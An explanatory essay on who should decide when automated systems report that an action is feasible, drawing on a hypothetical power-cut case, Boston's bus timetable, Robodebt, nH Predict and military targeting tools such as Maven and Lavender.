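# Who decides whether to act when an automated system reports that an action is possible

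## What a finding of feasibility says, and what it leaves open

A feasibility finding is an automated system's report that someone can carry out an action within the limits the system checks. Scheduling programs produce such findings when a timetable fits, access systems when they accept a password, and military planning software when a target is within range. None of these findings is a decision to act, though people often treat them as one. Who should make that decision, and how to keep it separate from the finding, are questions partly of engineering and partly of ethics, management and law.

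Suppose a transformer fails on a hot evening, and an electricity utility has to cut demand in one district by 6 megawatts before other equipment overheats. Its network software searches for homes to disconnect and reports that cutting off 4,000 of them, at an average of 1.5 kilowatts each, would meet the target and keep every line within its load limit. The report is correct, but while the network model includes each home's connection point and expected demand, it does not record which homes have someone who needs a ventilator to breathe.

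### Four questions about one switch

*Can the utility do this?* The software has answered that, and nothing else.

*May this person do it?* Suppose the engineer on shift has a login that works the switches, but the utility's rules reserve any cut of more than 1,000 homes for the duty manager. For a cut that large, the engineer has technical permission, meaning the computer system will accept the command, but lacks authorisation. Authorisation is a grant of power to act within a stated scope, made by someone entitled to give it. The duty manager holds the decision right, which is the recognised power to decide whether the utility makes a cut of this kind, including the power to refuse. When the manager uses that right to let a particular cut go ahead, that is an approval.

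Deciding whether anyone should make the cut calls for ethical judgement, based on what the cut is for, whom it will hurt and what happens if nobody makes it.

If a resident dies, those who might be held responsible include the manager who approved the cut, the engineer who threw the switches, the firm that sold the software, and whoever decided years earlier that the network model didn't need medical data.

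The answers can change independently. If the duty manager were at the console, the answer to "may" would change from no to yes, though the same ventilators would be at risk. If a wider failure would otherwise black out 60,000 homes, with far more ventilators among them, then perhaps someone should disconnect the 4,000, but the engineer still may not do it alone. Bucci and Lu make a similar distinction for automated systems in general in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They write that a system can perform a task accurately while outside the scope of its authority, and that it can stay inside that scope and still do damage if the scope is badly drawn.

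### What the software has checked

Optimisation theory gives the first question an exact form. Let $x$ describe a possible action. Here it is a long list with one entry per home, where $x_j = 1$ if the utility disconnects home $j$ and $x_j = 0$ if it does not. Each limit becomes a function $g_i$, written so that the limit holds whenever $g_i(x) \le 0$. For a line with capacity $c$ that would carry load $L(x)$, the function is simply $L(x) - c$. With $m$ limits on the list, the feasible set is

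$$F = \{\,x : g_i(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m\,\}.$$

The finding is only that the 4,000-home plan is a member of $F$. Membership depends on the $m$ functions and their data, so it doesn't show whether the plan respects a limit that nobody listed. If $v_j = 1$ for a home with a ventilator and $v_j = 0$ for a home without one, the missing constraint is $\sum_j v_j x_j \le 0$, which means that no disconnected home has a ventilator. The model has no $v_j$, so the software gives the same output for a district with no ventilators as for a district with thirty.

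Adding a constraint can only shrink $F$ or leave it unchanged. A new constraint may therefore always overturn a finding that a plan is feasible, whereas a plan that breaks a listed limit will still break it however many more are added. A finding that *no* plan is feasible is less secure than this suggests, because it depends on which actions the model can represent. For example, the utility could ask a cold-storage warehouse to switch off its compressors for an hour, but if $x$ has entries only for homes, the software can't include that option in a plan.

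The set $F$ also does not determine which of its members to pick. To choose one, an optimiser needs an objective function, a formula that ranks the feasible plans. If the warehouse has an entry in $x$ and the objective is to cut off as few customers as possible, the optimiser may well select the warehouse. If the objective is to minimise the compensation the utility will owe for spoiled goods, it may go back to the 4,000 homes. Each plan is optimal under its own formula, but neither computation shows whether that formula was the right one.

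### Different findings, different gaps

Not every finding comes from a search over a feasible set, and it matters what kind of check produced the green light.

An engineering check tests one proposed action against physical limits, such as line loads or the strength of a beam. It is usually the most trustworthy kind of finding, though a person still chose the safety margin. An optimiser's solution adds the claim that no other feasible plan does better by the stated objective. This makes it sound more like advice, and so easier to mistake for a decision.

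A score above a threshold is weaker than either. Suppose the utility had a model that estimated, from meter readings, the probability that a home was empty, and treated any home scoring 0.9 or more as safe to cut off. If the scores are accurate and all 4,000 homes score exactly 0.9, about 400 of them have people inside. The threshold reflects somebody's view of how many such mistakes are tolerable. The list that reaches the duty manager may label the homes "unoccupied" without showing their scores.

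An accepted credential shows that the login gives access, but a stolen login would work just as well. Even when the rightful holder is using it, a credential doesn't fully describe what that holder may do. Bucci and Lu point out that it can show that a system may perform a class of actions without capturing the purposes or conditions of the original grant. The engineer's login, for example, may exist so that staff can disconnect empty buildings before demolition, but nothing in the login restricts them to that use.

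A rule engine is software that compares each request with a list of written rules and returns "allow" when a rule permits the request. That "allow" may reflect a real decision, since a person with the decision right can settle a whole class of cases in advance with a standing rule of allow, ask or never. But the rule's author may never have imagined the present case. A rule that allows "load reduction in emergencies" will match cutting power to 4,000 homes as well as to forty.

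### Why "can" does not imply "ought"

The principle "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Kant, holds that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) write that an agent ought to do something in given circumstances *only if* the agent can do it in those circumstances, and they read "can" as "it is feasible that". This makes feasibility a necessary condition of obligation, but not a sufficient one. Nobody can fault the utility for failing to keep the whole district supplied if it is unable to, but its ability to disconnect 4,000 homes does not establish whether it should.

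The reverse inference, from "can" to "ought", fails. The utility can disconnect these 4,000 homes, but it can also leave them all connected and disconnect a different 4,000. If "can" implied "ought", it would have a duty to do each of these things, even though it cannot do both. If two duties also add up to a duty to do both together, the utility would be obliged to do the impossible, which "ought implies can" rules out.

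Inferring that someone has no obligation to act because they cannot also requires care. Stern argues in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?* that the principle is plausible in some form but that people are easily tempted to misconstrue it. With software, one such mistake is to treat "no feasible plan" as meaning "we cannot", and so as an excuse. The principle concerns what the agent is able to do, while the software reports only what is feasible within its model. The utility could still have phoned the warehouse, an option the model did not represent.

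Hardly anyone defends "can implies ought" as a principle, but Hasan Ozbekhan complained that technological societies act on it anyway. He worked in technology himself. CNTI's short biography, *Hasan Özbekhan*, lists him as director of planning from 1963 to 1969 at System Development Corporation, a Californian company that did military research and wrote software. The company published his paper on the subject, *The Triumph of Technology: 'Can' implies 'Ought'*, in 1967. He proposed that planners first establish norms, meaning statements of what they are trying to bring about and why, and then assess feasibility in light of those norms. He thought this would free policy from its "traditional prison of 'expediency'".

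It matters whether the utility sets its limits before it receives a plan. If it had first decided not to cut power to anyone who needs it to breathe, someone would have noticed on an ordinary working day that the utility could not keep this commitment using the network model. In the example, the 4,000-home plan arrives first, while a transformer is failing, so anyone who objects has to overturn a plan that already looks like the answer.

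### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to Just Tech's summary of the same title, he saw deciding as a computational activity that a programmer can ultimately write down, and choice as the product of judgement, which takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. In his terms, the software has decided on 4,000 homes, but nobody has yet chosen to cut them off. The terms are awkward here because a utility would call the duty manager's choice a decision.

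Better computers have not answered Weizenbaum's objection, because it concerns which tasks they should be given. He did think that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom, and readers may reasonably disagree about that. But in a passage from *Computer Power and Human Reason* that Berry (2023) quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, he grants that computers *can* make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes get them right. He argues that they "ought not be given such tasks" because they would reach their answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes a more general claim from the book, that the limits on the use of computers can be stated "only in terms of oughts".

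As a blanket ban, this goes too far. The book does not show that every basis a computer could use is unacceptable for every decision of consequence, and it gives little support for the word "necessarily" in the original sentence, on which the ban depends. A narrower claim is still defensible: even a correct answer from the software would leave open whether anyone was entitled to act on it.

Weizenbaum also worried about the fourth question. In a 1972 remark that Berry reproduces, he warned that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", and that people then lose any basis for challenging it. This is better read as a prediction about behaviour than as a logical consequence. The duty manager is still answerable when a screen displays a plan, but may well feel less so, and a bereaved family may find that everyone they speak to refers them to the software.

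### Where the person sits

Organisations that want a person involved usually call the arrangement either *human in the loop* or *human on the loop*. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person, the reviewer, approves. The 4,000-home plan stays on the screen until the duty manager accepts or refuses it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. The utility's software might start a ninety-second countdown and then open the switches by itself.

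Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, complains that people use the first phrase for both arrangements, and also for systems where nobody could step in. His test for the on-the-loop case is whether the supervisor has a real ability to abort. Ninety seconds is enough time to press a button, but probably not to find out who in the district is on a ventilator. The Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, can run without approval of each shot because, as Saxton notes, a missile skimming the sea allows only two or three seconds. People still make choices about such a system, but earlier, when they set its limits and switch it on.

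Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that the person exercises judgement. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it omits, despite contrary evidence. A duty manager who has a register of ventilator users in the desk drawer but approves the plan because the screen is green shows automation bias. *Rubber-stamping* is approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. A manager who clears forty plans a night at twenty seconds each is rubber-stamping, and may thoroughly distrust the software but have no time to examine the plans. Training might reduce automation bias, but it will do little for a manager who has only twenty seconds per plan.

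### Would a longer list of constraints do the job?

A good engineer would object that the database is only missing a column for ventilators. With that column and a matching constraint, the software would never again propose an action that cuts off someone's breathing. If every mistake were fixed this way, the feasible set would shrink until it contained only acceptable actions. A separate human judgement would then be redundant, and perhaps worse, since a tired manager can forget a consideration that the software would apply every time.

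The utility should add the column, since a check that runs every time is better than one that depends on somebody remembering to look in a desk drawer. But it is hard to know when the list is complete. A patient who came home from hospital yesterday with a ventilator is not yet on the register, so the software's output is the same as if there were no ventilator. Someone has to look outside the model to find out that there is one.

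The constraint can also be too strict. Some ventilators have backup batteries, and a twenty-minute power cut may be safe for a household even if a six-hour cut would kill someone there. A manager could phone the family or send a generator, but a flat prohibition removes the plan from $F$ before anyone has considered these options.

The constraints will eventually conflict. Suppose the utility also protects homes with dialysis machines, then homes with refrigerated insulin, then every resident over eighty during a heatwave. One evening the software reports that no feasible plan exists, but the district still has to shed 6 megawatts. Someone must now relax a constraint, and an empty feasible set gives no basis for choosing which one. The engineer could suggest replacing prohibitions with weights, so that a ventilator home counts as much as, say, 500 ordinary ones. The software would then always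 produce an answer, but a person would have to choose the number 500. That choice is an ethical judgement, and lengthening the list of constraints has moved it months earlier, quite possibly to a contractor with no decision right over anything.

A report that an action is possible does not authorize anyone to take it. A programmer can encode the rule that only the duty manager may cut off more than 1,000 homes, and the software can enforce it, but the rule is binding because the utility adopted it. Bucci and Lu state that no automated system generates authority of its own.

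For some actions, it is better to make the judgement in advance. A household circuit breaker cuts the power without consulting anyone, even if someone in the home depends on a ventilator. It guards against fire, the cases hardly differ from one another, and waiting for a person would defeat the purpose. The 4,000-home cut is very different because the harm depends on who lives in the homes, and the utility may have had other ways to shed the load.

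## Civil cases in which a calculation was treated as a decision

Unlike the utility and its 4,000 homes, Boston's school timetable, Australia's Robodebt scheme and a program called nH Predict are real. In each case, an organisation acted as though a calculation had settled more than it had. Only Boston's case is strictly about feasibility. Robodebt used tax data to infer what people had been entitled to, and nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home.

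### Boston's school start times

Many school districts spread their start times across the morning so that the same buses can serve several schools, as Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) explain in *From School Buses to Start Times*. A bus that drops children at one school at 7.30 can serve another at 8.30 and a third at 9.30. If each school needs ten buses, ten are enough for all three with staggered starts, while a common start would take thirty. Districts therefore decide when children start class partly by how many buses they need.

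In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a national competition for a better way to plan its bus routes and realign its start times, and a team from MIT won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes the routing algorithm, which assigns students to stops, combines stops into routes and then assigns vehicles to the routes. The 74, an education news site, reported that this took 30 minutes, compared with the 3,000 hours a team of ten staff had needed.

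With routing that fast, the team could work on start times for every school at once. In simplified form, let $z_{s,t} = 1$ if school $s$ starts at time $t$ and 0 if it does not, with exactly one start time per school. The model looks for the assignment that minimises

$$\sum_{s,t} a_{s,t}\, z_{s,t} \;+\; \sum_{s,t}\sum_{s',t'} b_{s,t,s',t'}\, z_{s,t}\, z_{s',t'}.$$

The numbers $a_{s,t}$ measure how badly a start time fits the district's priorities for that school, such as later mornings for teenagers, whose health early starts can damage. The numbers $b_{s,t,s',t'}$ estimate the bus costs that depend on how two schools' times fit together. Because of this second sum, moving one school can change the best time for another. This makes the result hard to explain to a parent whose son's school now opens at 7.30 because a high school elsewhere has moved to 8.30.

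The solver found a set of start times that the buses could serve and that scored well against the priorities the district had chosen. It did not assess whether those were the right priorities or whether families could live with the result. For example, a weight for "young children should finish early" doesn't account for when a particular parent gets off work.

The decision belonged to the Boston School Committee, the city's school board. In December 2017 it voted unanimously for the first start-time reform in 30 years. The team's paper, *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, credits the vote to the new method. But the committee had voted on a policy and its priorities, and most families saw the time for their own school only afterwards. The timetable would have changed start times at more than four in five schools. Many elementary schools would have opened much earlier and sent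 children home in the early afternoon, while their parents were still at work. Parents protested, and the district withdrew the timetable within weeks.

Dimitris Bertsimas, the MIT professor on the team, later said that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture", as K-12 Dive reported. He has a point, because any timetable disadvantages some people, including the old one, and the teenagers who would have slept longer were unlikely to attend meetings in large numbers. But a parent who would have to give up two hours' pay a day has not necessarily missed the big picture, and may be reporting a cost that nobody included in the calculation.

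The district shelved the new start times and kept the routing, which had already cut its bus fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017.

The model includes most of what matters about a bus route (cost, punctuality, the walk to the stop), but leaves out most of what matters to families when school start times change. Boston is the mildest of these cases, because a body with the authority to decide did vote, and people objected before the timetable took effect.

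### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It compared the incomes people had reported with tax office data, and it relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's income evenly over a period. The central calculation was a division by 26 and did not require an optimiser. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It traced the scheme to a proposal by the Department of Human Services, which the social services minister put forward as a budget measure in 2015.

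Take someone who is out of work and on benefit for 13 fortnights, then has a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 and claims nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, and averaging turns this into A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so that for earnings of $y$ it pays

$$b(y) = \max(0,\ 600 - 0.5y).$$

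The real rules had more bands, but this version is enough to show the error.

| | 13 fortnights out of work | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Correct benefit | A$600 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit on the averaged figure | A$100 | A$100 |

She received A$600 in each fortnight out of work and was entitled to all of it. On the averaged figure she should have received only A$100, so she appears to owe A$500 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$6,500. Crediting her with the A$100 that the same figure implies for each fortnight she worked would still leave an apparent debt of A$5,200.

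The error arises because benefit cannot fall below zero. Her benefit is already zero at A$1,200 a fortnight, so earning another A$800 does not reduce it further. Averaging counts that money as income in fortnights when she earned nothing, where it does reduce her benefit. If she had earned the same amount every fortnight, averaging would not have caused an error.

The calculation showed that her annual income looked high compared with what she had reported while on benefit. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and declared none of it would have the same annual total and, unlike her, would have been overpaid. The mismatch was a reason to make enquiries, but it did not show what each person had earned in each fortnight, which determined the benefit.

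The department should have answered that before it claimed a debt. Instead, its letters asked recipients to explain the difference, and if they did not, it could use the average. Someone whose employer had closed in 2012 might have no payslips left to send. In her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Holmes called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" for determining entitlement. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes her report's description of people "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

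Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) gives a smaller figure, more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, because it counts money collected rather than debts raised. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The commission heard evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

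People who challenged their debts could win, but each ruling corrected only the debt in question and left the averaging method in use. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued.

The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government cut to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, records these steps and the commission's finding that the scheme did not comply with the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act. A class action settlement in 2020 was worth A$1.2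 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The commission also recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services.

### nH Predict and the seventeenth day

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old who lived alone in Wisconsin, had a shattered left shoulder and was allergic to pain medicine. In 2019 the algorithm nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Medical notes from that June recorded her pain at the top of the scale, and she could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported her case in the first of four 2023 articles, which are reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*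 page.

Walter had a Medicare Advantage plan, a taxpayer-funded private alternative to Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Her insurer had hired NaviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, to manage nursing-home care. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and answers questions such as how much trouble she has eating with a spoon. The program finds similar people in a database of six million past patients, estimates how long the patient will stay, and gives a target discharge date.

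Such an estimate is based on other patients' stays. Suppose ten similar patients had stayed for 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 16, 19, 22, 25 and 30 days, an average of 16.6. An insurer that stopped paying for everyone on the 17th day would cut off four of the ten too early, one of them by almost two weeks. Past stays also don't show what patients needed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that length of stay is "not some biological variable", since some patients leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance.

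The tool had established roughly how long patients like Walter had stayed, but not whether she still needed skilled care. One of NaviHealth's physician reviewers was supposed to determine that from her records and Medicare's coverage criteria. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director asserted that she no longer met the criteria, citing the 16.6 days. More than a year later, after Walter had spent her life savings, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars.

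UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in May 2020, after Walter's denial. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show a 2022 target for case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and a 2023 target of less than 1 per cent. The company calculated this across a case manager's patients as a group. If $p_i$ is the projected stay of patient $i$ and $s_i$ the actual one, the 2023 target was

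$$\frac{\sum_i s_i - \sum_i p_i}{\sum_i p_i} < 0.01.$$

One case manager had 27 patients. If each had a projected stay of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the target would allow about four and a half extra days across all 27. The 2022 target would have allowed nearly 14. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient with a projected stay of 13.2 days whose doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. Keeping that patient for the full course would have used more extra days than either target allowed for all 27.

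The 2023 figure also included "short stays", among them patients who soon returned to hospital. A patient who deteriorated on the fifth day and left by ambulance would therefore make the target easier to meet.

UnitedHealth said that medical directors make adverse coverage decisions based on Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric". NaviHealth confirmed the 1 per cent target but said that it was one of several measures, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients' care or use it alone to judge staff. Former case managers described supervisors fixated on the target. One of them, Amber Lynch, said that the company fired her for missing her goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. The documents establish that the target existed, but the evidence of how far it drove particular denials comes mostly from a few former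 employees, some of them anonymous.

The company's reply could be true without answering the complaint, because a physician may sign every denial while the program supplies the date. When staff complained in 2021 that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for longer care, a supervisor told them that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of such complaints and trains its reviewers to read the whole file.

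Patients could appeal, but winning might extend payment by only a few days. Gloria Bent twice overturned NaviHealth's attempts to end payment for her husband Gary's care while he was recovering from brain surgery. A third denial came days after her second win, and she lost that appeal. Gary went home with a fever, and the next day an ambulance took him to hospital, where he spent three weeks with bacterial meningitis.

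KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reported on federal rules, effective January 2024, that limit how Medicare Advantage insurers use algorithms in coverage decisions. Medicare officials told STAT that an insurer may use software to help predict the length of a stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

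Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed four counts, including negligence and insurance bad faith, as Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025) reported. Two contract claims survived. They are based on UnitedHealth's coverage documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs allege that the nH Predict algorithm replaced them.

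The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose how the nH Predict tool works, whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations. UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code or the data. The company objected that one of the plaintiffs' questions rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage determinations, and the court left that dispute for later.

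The plaintiffs also argue, in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), that customers overpaid for their insurance because the premiums covered a promised review process that UnitedHealth did not deliver. Their motion to represent a class of patients is due by 31 December 2026. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the tool replaced the physicians.

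### Proof, silence and targets

The decimal in a stay of 16.6 days comes from the arithmetic, as did the exact sums on Robodebt's debt notices. Neither shows how well the figure fits the person it is applied to. But the decimal makes the stay look as if it were measured to within a couple of hours, and an objection such as "She still can't dress herself" sounds vague by comparison.

In all three cases, the people affected then had to supply the evidence against the figure, whether payslips, clinical notes or protests by angry parents. In one training document, NaviHealth told case managers that if a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, they should point out that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the purpose was to draw out evidence. It's a fair question to ask a nurse, as long as the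 insurer doesn't treat a weak answer as proof that the patient has recovered.

Once people have the burden of objecting, not objecting counts as agreement, and most people don't object. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2 per cent of denials and won roughly 90 per cent of those appeals. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the widely repeated "90% error rate" comes from the second figure. The success rate of appeals is not the tool's error rate, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

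Better data exist for a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility at all. PALTmed (2026) summarises a federal inspector general's review of 19 Medicare Advantage companies, in which patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of denials and the insurers overturned 95 per cent of those. About 17 per cent of all denials were therefore overturned. Nobody appealed the other 82 per cent, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 17 to 99 per cent.

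Only NaviHealth is known to have measured individual staff by how closely they agreed with a system. Robodebt involved a looser form of pressure, because the government had budgeted for the expected recoveries before anyone had established the debts. Boston seems to have had no comparable pressure, which may partly explain why the district could back down within weeks.

A target like NaviHealth's also makes the tool's accuracy hard to judge. If case managers bring stays to within 1 per cent of the projection, the projections will look very accurate when compared with actual stays, regardless of how much care patients needed. NaviHealth builds its database from providers' reports of how long patients received care, so a stay that ended early because of one estimate can help to shorten later estimates.

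## Military targeting: from proposed target to approved strike

People in a building that an air force has mistaken for a barracks can't contest the strike, unlike a patient whose insurer stopped paying, who could appeal, or Boston's parents, who could protest before the timetable took effect. The people in the building don't know that anyone has proposed a strike, so all the checking has to happen beforehand, and the people who do it work for the side planning the attack.

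### Six steps, and the software that speeds them up

Armed forces divide the work in different ways, but a planned air strike usually involves six steps.

| Step | What someone has to find out | What software can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What is at this location, and does it belong to the enemy? | Finding objects in imagery, combining reports, ranking targets |
| Verification | Does fresh evidence confirm it? | Comparing new images with old ones |
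| Choice of weapon | What would destroy it, and which unit could do so? | Matching targets with weapons and units |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Who else might the strike kill or injure? | Calculating blast effects |
| Legal review | Is the target lawful, and would the harm be excessive? | Finding and summarising documents |
| Commander's approval | Should this strike go ahead? | Displaying the plan and sending the order |

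The US military does much of this work in the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can ask it for a list of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. It then finds the best-placed unit and generates a plan of attack, including which munitions to use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that the military could now go from identifying a target to "actioning that target, all from one system".

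Choosing a weapon produces a feasibility finding in the strict sense, such as that a particular unit can destroy a particular building with a particular missile. Verification checks the facts, and the last three steps concern whether the strike should happen. Maven saves the most time in identifying targets and choosing weapons. Faster planning doesn't give lawyers or commanders more time to consider each plan, and it may give them many more plans to review.

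The later steps also depend on the earlier ones for their facts. Suppose the records list a building as a barracks with no civilians inside, but one such record in a hundred is out of date and the building now holds 150 civilians, all of whom a strike would kill. If $H$ is the number of civilian deaths and $p$ the probability that the record is wrong, then

$$E[H] = (1-p)\,E[H \mid \text{record right}] + p\,E[H \mid \text{record wrong}].$$

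The first term is zero and the second is 0.01 × 150, or 1.5 deaths. A planner who assumes the record is correct will report zero. Over 1,000 such targets, the expected toll is 1,500 deaths at ten sites, even though the estimate for each target will have been zero.

An automated system can also identify a vehicle correctly without establishing who is in it, which a commander needs to know before deciding to fire. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a 2019 night raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, said that two friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost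 an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The military then gave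 officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the intelligence behind each name.

That approval was a standing rule, as defined earlier, and it left little for the reviewer of each target to do. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that the person was a man. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

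The sources described errors such as misidentifying a man who shared a fighter's name or used a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. Checking that the target was a man would catch few of these errors, since these men would all pass. Even a conscientious officer couldn't have caught them in 20 seconds without looking at the underlying intelligence.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

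The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does. They conflict less over review, because the military described what its analysts are required to do and the officers described what they say happened. Six insiders gave similar accounts, which is meaningful evidence, but readers can't tell how much of the military they saw, and the 20-second figure comes from one man describing his own work. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target, and how many they refused, would do more to settle the matter than either account.

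### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a conflict research group, spent months identifying the victims and reports the results in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The group has named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and estimates the full toll at 157 to 168.

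The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. The US target database still listed the site as military.

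An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had linked that tool to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

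The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, some three years after the entrances appeared. Old imagery therefore can't be the whole explanation, because even seven-year-old images should have shown that the site had changed.

#### What the reviewers had in front of them

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders reviewed the software's target before the missile strike, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's investigation. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout.

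Five reviews are safer than one only if they are independent. If each reviewer separately had an 80 per cent chance of noticing the error, the chance of all five missing it would be $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five relied on the same database entry, the later reviews added almost no protection. When an entry wrongly lists a school as a naval facility, a lawyer can correctly advise that a naval facility is a lawful target and still clear a strike on the school.

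Someone therefore had to look outside the entry. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), Albergotti notes that an internet search could have prevented the disaster, and that the school appeared even in Iranian business listings. He describes a review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, in which people who notice an anomaly can request a computer comparison of satellite images to check the target for changes. But the comparison is useful for spotting anomalies that people miss, and reviewers request it only after they have noticed one themselves. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

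Military procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is not publicly known whether US Central Command, which ran the campaign, vetted its targets.

After diplomatic talks collapsed, planners had a matter of days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed Minab. If planners had five days, one person working twelve hours a day would have had 3.6 minutes per target. Ten people would have had 36 minutes per target, which is enough to look at a recent photograph and search for the name of the place.

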